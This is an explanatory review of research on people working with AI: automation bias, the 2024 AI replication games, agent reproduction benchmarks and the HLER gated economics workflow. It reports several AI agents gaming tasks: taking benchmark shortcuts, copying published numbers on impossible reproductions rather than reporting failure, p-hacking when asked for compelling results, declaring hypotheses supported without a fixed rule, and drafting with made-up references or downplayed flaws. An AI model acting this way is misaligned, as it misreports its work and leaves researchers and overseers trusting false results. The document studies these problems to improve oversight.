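In an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Alex Moehring describes a study he co-authored in which fact-checkers relied too little on an AI. The AI gave the probability that a statement was true. When it was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than they would have by accepting its answer, and they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% confident. Moehring and his colleagues attribute this mostly to people overrating their own information, and less to people underrating the AI.

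In a second experiment that Moehring describes, an AI outperformed about three-quarters of more than 225 radiologists reading chest X-rays, yet access to it did not improve their average accuracy. They became more accurate when the AI's predictions were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain. This was partly because the radiologists gave the AI's reading too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. A researcher can make the same mistake by taking an assistant's agreement as confirmation when both have relied on the same few papers. King raises this concern about scientists and AI systems that share literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

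### When a pair beats the better of the two

The results of these experiments differ, partly because of the relative skill of the person and the machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The pair beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

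In one set of experiments, people sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. But when the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the pair 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This hypothesis is plausible, because someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI.

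If this holds for research, giving humans the final decision will do more harm as assistants become more capable than their users, unless people change what they decide about. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision on the whole answer. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Research is easier to divide than these figures suggest. In the vote-by-mail study, for example, it would be sensible to let the machine rerun the old estimates but require a person to decide what counts as universal mail voting.

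The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same shortfall in almost entirely different experiments with generative AI, so it is not limited to older systems. But the update includes only peer-reviewed work, so the models tested are usually no longer the latest.

People and machines can do better together when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed several people with several models were more accurate than people or models alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. This benefit depends on each member reaching an answer separately. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first loses some of that independence.

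Another approach is to hide the AI's advice where it is likely to mislead. The knee-scan researchers estimated that this would have cut the misleading cases by 42%, but total mistakes by only 9%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* reports simulations in which withholding poor advice helped when the person performed better than the AI, but showing all the advice was preferable when the AI performed better.

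### Why explanations often fail

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that explanations of an AI's advice often make the system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. People tend to save mental effort, and a plausible explanation can make further checking seem unnecessary.

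In an experiment reported by RSNA, a North American society of radiologists, physicians read X-rays with AI advice and one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation marked the part of the image behind the diagnosis, and a global one showed similar past cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Compared with global explanations, local ones made correct advice more persuasive but gave no extra protection against wrong advice.

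A 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians' accuracy dropped by more than 11 percentage points when the advice came without explanations, and still dropped by about nine when it came with them.

When Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the evidence in 2024, they found no significant effect from either explanations or confidence levels. In their 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This may be because a language model can answer follow-up questions, though nobody has shown this. The larger gains don't mean that people catch more errors. If an explanation persuades people to follow a system that is usually right, their average score goes up even if they accept every one of its mistakes.

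Feedback may matter more. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. When participants learned whether their answers were right, human–AI pairs given explanations tended to do better than the better partner working alone, but without that feedback they tended to do worse. This finding is tentative because it rests on comparisons between different studies. Researchers seldom get such feedback. An economist may never learn that a variable was wrong, whereas a radiologist may learn within weeks what a surgeon found.

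Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that push people to verify the answer independently, because more effort spent on verification has reduced complacency. An assistant that codes election laws, for example, would put a link to the statute next to each coded date instead of a paragraph on why the coding is reasonable. Such proposals need testing too. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* surveys the review literature and finds that reviews mostly recommend remedies without assessing whether they work.

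### How far this applies to researchers

None of these experiments gave working scientists wrong advice about their own research. The participants were students, online volunteers, clinicians, recruiters and fact-checkers. Most of the machines produced a label or a score, whereas a research agent produces code, tables and pages of fluent argument.

The tendency to accept wrong advice probably carries over to scientists, since it appears in novices and specialists, on easy and hard tasks, and among people who know that the machine makes mistakes. The measured rates may not carry over. Clinicians in the knee-scan test needed roughly ten seconds per scan, and the experimenters had a reliable diagnosis to score them against, whereas checking a regression can take days. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti cite link harder verification to more undue trust, which suggests that researchers may do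 worse than the clinicians. But researchers can also rerun an analysis, ask a colleague or take more time, and their reputations are at stake when they publish.

More direct evidence comes from the AI replication games, in which researchers with AI help missed coding errors. Zhu and Wang also designed their three approval gates with automation bias in mind. Surveys of scientists are weaker evidence on this point. Many scientists report that checking is hard, but they can't report errors they never noticed, and the clinicians' denials are a reason to distrust self-assessment.

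A researcher can produce a correct result and still understand it poorly. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that scientists trust AI too readily because it seems to overcome their limits of time, attention and objectivity. They describe three illusions. Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also believe the tools have no standpoint, although the training data and the developers' choices give them one. If a whole field works this way, it may understand less even as it produces more research, and have fewer competing methods to expose its mistakes.

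An obvious objection to Messeri and Crockett's argument is that scientists have always relied on other people's understanding. Biologists use statistical software they could not write, and physicists trust detectors that other people built. Messeri and Crockett would need to show that AI makes the problem worse, but their paper argues from psychology and the social study of science and includes no experiment on scientists using AI. It does identify a risk that an error rate would not measure, which is that a research group is poorly placed to notice when a method stops working if none of its members can explain why it works.

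### Learning a skill with the AI switched on

An experiment with software developers gives some support to the worry that assistants erode the skill needed to supervise them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could produce the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

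The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the marks (given as 17% in the paper). They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The biggest gap was on debugging, the skill a person needs to find faults in an AI's code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

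How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24% and were the slowest. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may have asked better questions.

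The developers who used AI reported having learned less than the others did, and they were right. This result does not fit well with the illusion of understanding, because the developers knew they had missed something, unlike the clinicians who denied being misled.

Other studies are consistent with these findings, but their evidence about cause is weaker. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), easier access led people to ask for more help, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users who appeared on the rosters of elite contests. Those users may have used AI to practise more effectively, or they may have been likely to improve anyway.

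*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that none of this proves that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments measure learning in small groups over short periods, while usage data cover millions of people but don't record what they learned. Shen and Tamkin quizzed participants minutes after the task, whereas a doctorate takes years. A department can test its own students without waiting for long-term studies, by giving them a flawed analysis and no assistant and seeing whether they find the flaw.

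## The AI replication games

The AI replication games were a randomised experiment on how well researchers check published studies with and without ChatGPT. The Institute for Replication (I4R), which rechecks published research, held them in 2024. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 288 researchers in 103 teams, which worked without AI, with ChatGPT's help, or with ChatGPT in charge.

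The games were closer to real research than the tests with invented diseases and knee scans, because participants spent up to a day on real papers. They also compared people alone, people with AI and something close to AI alone. However, the teams were looking for the human authors' mistakes in those papers, so the games can show whether an assistant makes people better or worse at checking, but not how many of the assistant's own mistakes people catch.

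### Seven hours with other people's code

I4R held seven events between February and November 2024. The first six were in Toronto, Ottawa, Sheffield, Cornell, Bogotá and Tilburg, and the last was online. Participants ranged from master's students to professors. The organisers grouped them by preferred software (Stata or R) and by whether they attended in person. They then formed teams of about three at random and randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions.

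The 33 human-only teams could not use any AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. They uploaded the paper, code and data without reading them, and ran only code that ChatGPT gave them, apart from small fixes such as file paths. The organisers trusted them to follow these rules. Everyone with access to ChatGPT first had an hour of training in using it.

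At nine in the morning each team received a paper and its replication package, meaning the data and code that its authors had published. The team then had seven hours for three tasks:

- Reproduce a few of the main results by running the authors' own code on their own data, which is known as computational reproduction.
- Find coding errors and irregularities in the data.
- Propose two robustness checks, and run them if possible. A robustness check is an extra analysis that tests whether a conclusion survives a reasonable change of method.

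The twelve studies came from leading social science journals and covered subjects from electricity prices to favouritism on the game show *The Price Is Right*. I4R already knew of errors in each study but had not made them public, so neither the participants nor ChatGPT could look them up. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes some of these errors. In a study of terrorism in the European Union, the code gave countries with no attacks a rate above zero. It also recorded zero attacks for some countries in years before they joined the EU, when the dataset didn't cover them. In a study of housing discrimination, a variable for people of colour grouped those recorded as "other" with white people.

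The organisers called an error major if it could in theory affect the claims being tested, and all of these could. Minor errors, such as a missing software package, were usually easy to fix and did not threaten the conclusions.

### What the teams achieved

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes taken, if successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
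| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

The AI-led teams did badly in almost every respect. Six of them produced no good robustness check, mostly because their proposals were unclear or repeated what the original authors had already done.

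The AI-assisted teams matched the human-only teams on most tasks but found fewer than half as many major errors. After adjusting for event, software, team size, seniority and attendance, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors per team than human-only teams (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74 fewer). AI-led teams found 1.34 fewer than human-only teams (0.66 to 2.02 fewer). AI-assisted teams found an estimated 0.31 more minor errors than human-only teams, but the interval runs from 0.46 fewer to 1.08 more, so there is no clear difference.

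The similarity in reproduction rates is also uncertain. The adjusted difference was only 2 percentage points, but the data are compatible with AI-assisted teams being anywhere from 14 points worse to 11 points better.

ChatGPT did not save the AI-assisted teams a measurable amount of time, though participants from these teams said in focus groups in April 2025 that it had sped up their work. It may have helped with particular steps, but their impression is a weak basis for deciding whether the tool was worth using.

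Adding ChatGPT did not clearly improve any outcome, and it worsened the one that matters most for whether a finding is true. Based on the 2024 results of Vaccaro and colleagues, one would expect a gain, because people were much better than ChatGPT at checking these studies.

### How a successful reproduction can hide an error

A computational reproduction shows that a study's code produces the numbers in the paper, but not that the code is right. In the terrorism study, the faulty attack rate goes into the analysis without an error message, and the program prints the published estimate. Similarly, code that joins two datasets incorrectly can duplicate rows and still run without an error.

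Three of the organisers had reproduced all the chosen results beforehand with only small changes, such as correcting file paths. The first task was therefore mainly to get someone else's code to run on a different computer. An AI assistant can fix a path or find the right file, and the team can then match the published table without reading how the authors built their variables. Reproduction rates were 94% without AI and 91% with it, so a journal that tracked only those rates might have concluded that ChatGPT did no harm.

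A check that starts with the final dataset also misses many decisions made before that point. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes independent checks of 64 articles in a leading psychology journal. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the original authors' final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data. The hard part was reconstructing how the original authors had cleaned the data, excluded participants and constructed variables. An assistant that only reruns the final analysis does not check those steps.

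The games also give little support for relying on unaided people. Across all three conditions, the average team missed 85% of the known errors in seven hours. The adjusted estimates imply that human-only teams found roughly 22% of them, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%. The 4-point gap between the human-only and AI-assisted teams is not statistically significant on this measure, so the evidence that assistance did harm comes from the count of major errors.

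### Possible causes

Over-reliance on ChatGPT is an obvious possible explanation, since a team might accept its account of what the code does and stop checking. The number of prompts each team sent, recorded in the chat transcripts, provides a rough test of this. In the 2025 version, AI-assisted teams that sent fewer prompts found more errors, and Brodeur and colleagues suggested that some teams had relied on ChatGPT too much. In the published version, which uses different error counts, teams that sent fewer prompts found fewer errors, and none of the differences was significant at the usual 5% level. The number of prompts is also a poor measure of reliance, because a team that sends fifty sceptical questions may be relying on the AI less than one that sends a single request and accepts the answer.

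AI-assisted and human-only teams found about the same number of errors in data preparation. The AI-assisted teams' shortfall was mainly in errors in the regression analysis, such as control variables that differed from those described in the article. Finding these requires comparing the code closely with the article, which a team working from ChatGPT's summary of either might not do. This explanation is a guess, and the difference in regression errors narrowly missed significance (AI-assisted teams found 0.60 fewer, with an interval from 1.26 fewer to 0.06 more).

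Participants from AI-assisted teams said afterwards that they had given ChatGPT small jobs, such as writing routine code and finding files, and made the conceptual decisions themselves. Their account fits less well with simple over-reliance. But they already knew the main results by then, and people who rely too much on a machine don't always notice, as the clinicians in the knee-scan test showed.

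Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that skilled programmers may have tried harder when they had no AI, and that people with ChatGPT may have felt less responsible for the work. If so, the experiment did not isolate the quality of ChatGPT's help, but it may have captured a difference in effort that also occurs in real laboratories.

ChatGPT does not seem to have distracted teams with imaginary errors. AI-assisted teams reported no more false errors than human-only teams did.

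### How firm is the finding on major errors?

Both versions of the paper report the finding, but their error counts differ. Human-only teams found an average of 1.36 major errors in the 2025 version and 1.70 in the 2026 version. The counts of minor errors changed more, with human-only teams finding more than AI-assisted teams in the first version but fewer in the second. Because the organisers had to judge which errors were genuine and which were major, the gap in major errors is more convincing for having appeared under both sets of counts.

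The difference should still be treated with caution because it only just reaches significance without the statistical adjustments (p = 0.049). The number of major errors found also varied widely among human-only teams (mean 1.7, standard deviation 2.6), so a few very successful teams probably account for much of the average.

In the 2025 version, the gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams appeared only among those using Stata. The reported shares imply about 15 human-only and 16 AI-assisted Stata teams. Stata and R teams worked on different papers, so a handful of studies may be responsible for the result. Human-only teams also averaged somewhat more coding experience, 9.4 years against 8.0. That difference could easily arise by chance, but experienced programmers may well find more errors, and the analysis adjusted for seniority but not for years of coding.

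The setting limits what the games can show about everyday research. Participants became co-authors however well they did, and they earned nothing for finding errors. They had one day to check unfamiliar papers. A researcher who uses an assistant on her own study knows the data better, but she may also be less suspicious of results she hopes are true. We can't tell from the games which matters more. Because I4R chose studies that it knew contained errors, the number of errors per paper can't be generalized to social science as a whole.

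The AI was also much weaker than today's. Teams mainly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. ChatGPT could read files and run Python, but the twelve studies used Stata or R, so people often had to run the commands themselves and paste back the results. At the last three events, teams also had access to o1-preview, a model built for longer reasoning, but it could not process files.

### Reproducing papers with the agents of 2026

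The AI-led teams' 37% success rate is out of date. A common test of this skill is CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives a paper's code, data and basic instructions, and must get the code to run and answer questions about the results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent scored 19% at the hardest level when the test came out in 2024.

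By June 2026 the best agents had nearly perfect scores. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the agents' logs and found that 15 of the 45 original tasks contained errors and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. They then built a corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, with 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and social science. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39, and several running OpenAI models solved 38 (97.4%). The best agents also scored 100% on another 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics.

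The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, but 51% in another agent. When it failed there, it had often abandoned the original code and tried to read an answer off a chart.

High scores on CORE-Bench also don't guarantee success with ordinary replication packages. Alizadeh and colleagues built a test from 54 social science papers with 221 results to reproduce. They removed information that identified the papers but didn't fix problems with the original code, such as missing software and file paths that worked only on the authors' computers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, reproduced 93.4% of the results and got every tested result right in 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, reproduced 62.1% and got every tested result right in 35.8% of the papers. Codex with the same model had solved 38 of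 the 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1.

This may be partly because agents can recognise papers or find their results. Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on the social science tasks in the original CORE-Bench when they could see titles and authors. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed that information, Claude Code scored 89% and Codex 77%.

These are still large improvements on 2024, and they extend to large-scale work. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) applied an automated workflow to 92 political science studies and reproduced 87% of them from start to finish. The rest failed because their replication materials were incomplete. Brodeur and colleagues quote an estimate that reproducing one economics paper costs about $365 on average, so a journal could reasonably have an agent try first and pay people to investigate the failures.

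Those investigations could become the larger job. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated workflow on 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A flag may point to a serious mistake or a trivial mismatch, and someone has to check which. The workflow also ran a robustness check on 1,908 articles, and in 963 of them, removing a single unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. The AI-led teams managed far less in 2024, but running one chosen check on many papers is easier than deciding which check a particular paper needs.

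### Five people and a GPT-5.4 agent

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether a modern agent helps people reproduce papers. Five of the authors, all with master's degrees in data science, worked on 20 papers from machine learning and social science. Each person attempted five papers with Codex running GPT-5.4 and five without generative AI, in random order. This gave 25 sessions of each kind, each limited to three hours.

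Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it (p = 0.0018). The true difference is probably larger, because five sessions without the agent reached the time limit and none with it did. In the games, by contrast, ChatGPT saved no measurable time.

The agent did most of the work. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, it finished without human help once someone had started it. In the other six, people's help ranged from making small suggestions to correcting a major error and redirecting the agent. The agent at least partly resolved all but 2 of the 114 obstacles it recorded, while people working alone left 11 of their 60 unresolved.

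Nadgir and colleagues measured speed. They didn't assess whether the reproductions were correct or ask anyone to look for mistakes in the original code. They acknowledge that reproducing a paper by hand helps the researcher understand the code and data, a benefit they didn't measure. The exact size of the speed-up may not apply to other researchers, because there were only five participants, who also co-wrote the study and knew when they had an agent.

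The 19 sessions without human help also show how easily oversight can become nominal. A person was present and could have stopped the agent at any time, but did not need to open the code to finish. The agent's stated confidence would not have helped them decide where to look either, because it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in Nadgir and colleagues' separate reliability tests.

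### Agents that have seen the published answer

A reproduction is useful as a check only if the agent would report a failure. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with ten tasks that were impossible because necessary data or code were missing. The right response was to say that the result could not be reproduced, and both agents did so every time when they were given only the code and data.

When the agents also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%. When they failed, the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. A person who compared that number with the published table would find a perfect match and might approve the result.

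Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the agents to explore defensible alternative analyses and choose the results closest to the published ones. Accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. The agents also had the paper in this test, so the fairest comparison is with their accuracy when they had the paper but not this prompt, which was 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex. On that comparison, the prompt reduced Codex's accuracy but not Claude Code's. Ten tasks, each run three times, are too few to say much about the difference between the two agents.

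As a simple precaution, anyone using an agent to check a paper can therefore give it the code and data, withhold the published results, and compare the numbers afterwards. A strong agent loses little accuracy this way. Across all 221 tasks, Claude Code scored 93.4% without the paper and 94.5% with it.

### Does AI assistance still make people miss serious errors?

None of these 2026 studies retested the finding on major errors. The benchmarks measured agents working alone, and Nadgir and colleagues measured how long people took. To repeat the test from the games, researchers would need studies with known but unpublished coding errors, and would have to compare how many of those errors people find with and without a current agent.

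A modern agent could make people better or worse at finding errors. It can read a whole replication package, and it may point out a miscoded variable that both GPT-4o and a tired researcher would have missed. But it can also do so much of the work that nobody looks at the code, and then people would find only the errors that the agent reports.

A retest should therefore include agents working alone, with people checking afterwards which reported errors are real. Suppose people with an agent found four major errors per paper and people without one found two. If the agent alone also found four, the people working with it would have added nothing to the search. Paying participants for each real error they found would also help, since weak incentives are one of the main reasons to doubt the 2024 result. I4R's *Games & Events* lists an online event on sports and exercise research, "Forensic AI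 Games", for 2 November 2026. The event may produce relevant evidence.

Until someone runs such a test, a research group can let an agent get the code running and have one person review how the key variables were made before seeing the agent's summary. This need not take long, since human-only teams in the games that found a major error took an average of 110 minutes to find their first.

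## Three human approval gates in an automated economics workflow

In the HLER workflow (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), people step in while an AI is still producing a study, whereas people in the AI replication games looked for errors in studies that others had finished. The AI proposes questions, criticises research designs and writes the paper, and a person decides at three approval gates. In a June 2026 Cambridge working paper, Zhu, Wang and Weilong Zhang report critical failures in 16% of HLER runs, compared with 72% for a version without gates in which the AI also wrote its own code for the data and statistics.

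The benefit of human oversight is probably smaller than this seemingly strong evidence suggests, because a flawed study that the person refused to approve did not count as a failure.

### From a dataset to a draft paper

HLER divides a study among eight agents, and a coordinating program passes the work from one to the next. Two of the agents run fixed code, which always gives the same output for the same input. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, handles the parts that need reasoning, such as proposing questions and interpreting results.

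1. The data audit agent lists the variables in the dataset.
2. The data profiling agent summarises them, including how much is missing and which variables move together.
3. The question agent proposes several research questions. At the first gate, a person chooses one.
4. The data construction agent builds the sample with fixed code.
5. The identification agent assesses the identification strategy, which is the argument that a pattern in the data shows cause and effect. At the second gate, a person decides whether to accept it.
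6. The estimation agent runs the statistical models with fixed code.
7. The drafting agent writes the paper.
8. The review agent criticises the draft and can ask for more analysis. At the third gate, a person decides whether the study is fit to publish.

An earlier version of the workflow had only the first and last gates. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a run of this version on a long-running Chinese health and nutrition survey. The researcher asked for a study of rural women's work. The question agent proposed eight questions, seven of them feasible, and the researcher picked the highest-ranked one, on whether education narrows the occupational gender gap. The workflow then analysed 19,466 observations and revised its draft over three rounds. A typical run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost between $0.80 and $1.50 in AI fees.

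Some of HLER's advantage may have little to do with the person. In the March tests, 87% of the question agent's proposals were feasible when it had the audit and the profile, compared with 41% when it knew only the dataset's name and a broad topic. Both figures cover all the proposed questions, before anyone had chosen among them.

### Why two gates come before the results

A researcher who has seen the results can easily come to prefer the question or method that produced the most interesting result. Many social scientists guard against this by preregistering, which means publishing a plan before analysing the data, but they still have to stick to the plan. HLER enforces the order of the steps, so the person cannot see any estimates before choosing the question, or the final estimates before approving the identification strategy.

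This matters more with agents because they can try many analyses in minutes. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the roughly 5% expected from a test planned in advance.

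Even a small search can distort a test. In a worked example from the same paper, an agent chooses between two analyses and is more likely to report the first when its p-value is smaller. In the cases where it reports the first analysis, a test with a nominal 5% error rate gives a false positive 9.75% of the time.

HLER's early gates do not fully prevent selection based on results. In the March version, the profiling agent calculated correlations before the question agent proposed anything, so a question could reach the person because the data already hinted at an answer. The review agent could also ask for alternative models after the results were in. The last gate adds another risk. Zhu and Wang described it in March as a decision on whether a paper is credible and interesting enough to finalise, and a person who rejects dull results there brings back the selection that the early gates are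 meant to prevent. In the same paper, they warn that testing many of HLER's hypotheses and reporting only the significant one would be "a form of automated p-hacking".

Even after a person approves the question and the method, an agent can still draw different conclusions from similar estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely changed. It did this by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. A person at the second gate could approve that rule along with the method. The rule could be, for example, that the hypothesis has support only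 if four of six estimates are negative and significant.

### The main experiment

Zhu and Wang ran each version of the workflow 100 times, 25 times on each of four datasets. The three modern datasets were UK Biobank, the Chinese health and nutrition survey, and a Chinese study of health and retirement. The fourth was a set of population registers from Liaoning, in north-east China, covering roughly 1749 to 1909.

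Both versions used the same model, and the reasoning agents they shared had identical instructions. The two differences were that the comparison version had no gates and that its AI wrote the code for building the data and estimating the effects.

Three reviewers, all economists or quantitative social scientists with doctorates, judged every run on three criteria. A run passed a criterion if at least two reviewers agreed that it did.

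| | Gates and fixed code | No gates, AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible with the available data | 83% | 37% |
| Credible identification strategy | 65% | 31% |
| Text, results and references consistent | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a critical failure | 16% | 72% |

The reviewers also classified each failed run by its main type of failure. Each version was run 100 times, so the counts are also percentages.

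| Main type of failure | Gates and fixed code | No gates, AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Question the data could not answer | 4 | 17 |
| Error in data processing or code | 1 | 1 |
| Weak identification strategy | 5 | 15 |
| Made-up references or facts | 3 | 21 |
| Text that contradicted the results | 3 | 18 |

Zhu and Wang take the second row as confirmation that fixed code is reliable, but the version with AI-written code also had only one such failure. Fixed code may have helped less directly, by giving the drafting agent dependable numbers to report. The other rows may also include runs with data errors, because a run with several flaws is counted only under its worst one.

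The gap between the versions was widest for the Liaoning registers, where 16% of runs failed with gates and fixed code and 88% failed without them. Zhu and Wang suggest that their safeguards help most where the model has seen the least similar material. As a rough measure of familiarity, they counted search results in PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical papers, and found 2 for the Liaoning data and 18,601 for UK Biobank. But the retirement study had the narrowest gap of all (20% against 64%) despite having the fewest results of the three modern datasets (5,175), so the pattern depends on one unusual dataset.

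### The health-insurance study that the person refused

One run used the China Health and Nutrition Survey to test whether a public insurance scheme for rural residents had reduced inflammation, measured by a protein in the blood. The workflow proposed comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began around 2006. The question was plausible and the blood test was an objective outcome, so the study passed the first gate.

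The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. A check run by fixed code showed that they were already diverging before the scheme began (t = −4, p < 0.001), so a later difference could not be attributed to insurance.

The early drafts played down this problem and treated analyses of smaller samples as possible fixes. Over several rounds of AI review, the problem went from a concern to a reason not to publish. At the third gate, the person refused to approve the study because the effect could not be interpreted as causal.

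This was the right decision, but it came late. The warning had appeared at the identification stage, and the second gate is meant to catch this kind of flaw. Zhu and Wang don't explain why the study passed that gate. Because the AI was so cheap to run, the delay mainly wasted the person's time, but it also created a risk that a smoother draft would have persuaded them.

The person stopped the inflammation study, but the workflow corrected another study with a similar flaw. That study found that older people with insurance for urban employees spent more on outpatient care. However, people often moved into that insurance when they retired, and they may have retired because they were ill. After AI review, the final draft described an association instead of an effect and toned down its policy claims.

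### How many of the studies were flawed?

Under the experiment's rules, the refused inflammation study counts as a success, because a run fails only if the workflow approves or advances a flawed study. The version without gates had nobody to refuse a study, so every flawed study it produced counted as a failure.

With gates and fixed code, 35 of the 100 runs failed the identification criterion, but only 16 counted as failures. The headline figure therefore omits at least 19 flawed runs.

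With gates, 17 runs failed on feasibility, 22 on consistency and 35 on the remaining criterion. The number of runs with at least one flaw is therefore between 35, if those runs include all the other failures, and 74, if no run failed more than one criterion. A total of 74 would be no better than the version without gates, but it is unlikely. Without gates, the same runs tended to fail all three criteria, so the 63, 69 and 71 failures came from only about 72 runs. With a similar overlap, the total with gates would be not much above 35.

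By that count, HLER roughly halved the number of flawed studies, from 72 to above 35. This is still a large improvement, and the scores on all three criteria support it, but it is much smaller than the fall from 72 to 16.

The 16% figure is also wrong for someone deciding whether to trust an approved study, who needs the share of approved studies that are flawed. If the 19 missing runs were all refusals, the person approved at most 81 studies, and the 16 flawed ones would be about 20% of them. The person would have caught at least 19 of 35 flawed studies, or 54%. Nobody can work out how many sound studies the person also refused.

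The main text and appendices leave three gaps that bear on this:

- Zhu and Wang do not report how many runs the person stopped, or at which gate.
- They refer to the gatekeeper only as the human PI (principal investigator). They don't report who that was, whether several people took turns, or whether the authors did it themselves. A designer of HLER would know its usual mistakes better than a new user would.
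- The reviewers were not supposed to know which version had produced a run, but they assessed gate decisions as well as finished papers. Only one version could end in a refusal, so any refusal they read would have revealed it. The paper does not mention any step to hide this.

Zhu and Wang are open about the counting rule and have a reply to the complaint about it. They say the rule reflects HLER's purpose, which is to keep unreliable claims from going forward, not to make every run produce a publishable paper. They argue that reliability should include keeping incorrect work from spreading as well as producing correct work.

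A journal editor would rather receive 16 bad papers than 72, whether the gates improved the others or blocked them. But rejecting every study would produce a failure rate of zero, so the rate needs to appear alongside the number of sound studies that got through. In this experiment, at most 65 gated runs could have passed all three criteria, compared with about 28 without gates.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the ungated version, because few researchers would submit its papers without reading them. A third group of runs could have used the ungated workflow and given the same person one chance to reject each finished paper. That would have shown what the early gates add to ordinary final sign-off, which a research group needs to know before adopting them.

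### Gates or fixed code?

Zhu and Wang ran another 80 studies on two of the datasets, 20 with each combination of the two safeguards, to separate their effects. An experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes is called an ablation.

| Share of runs that failed | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

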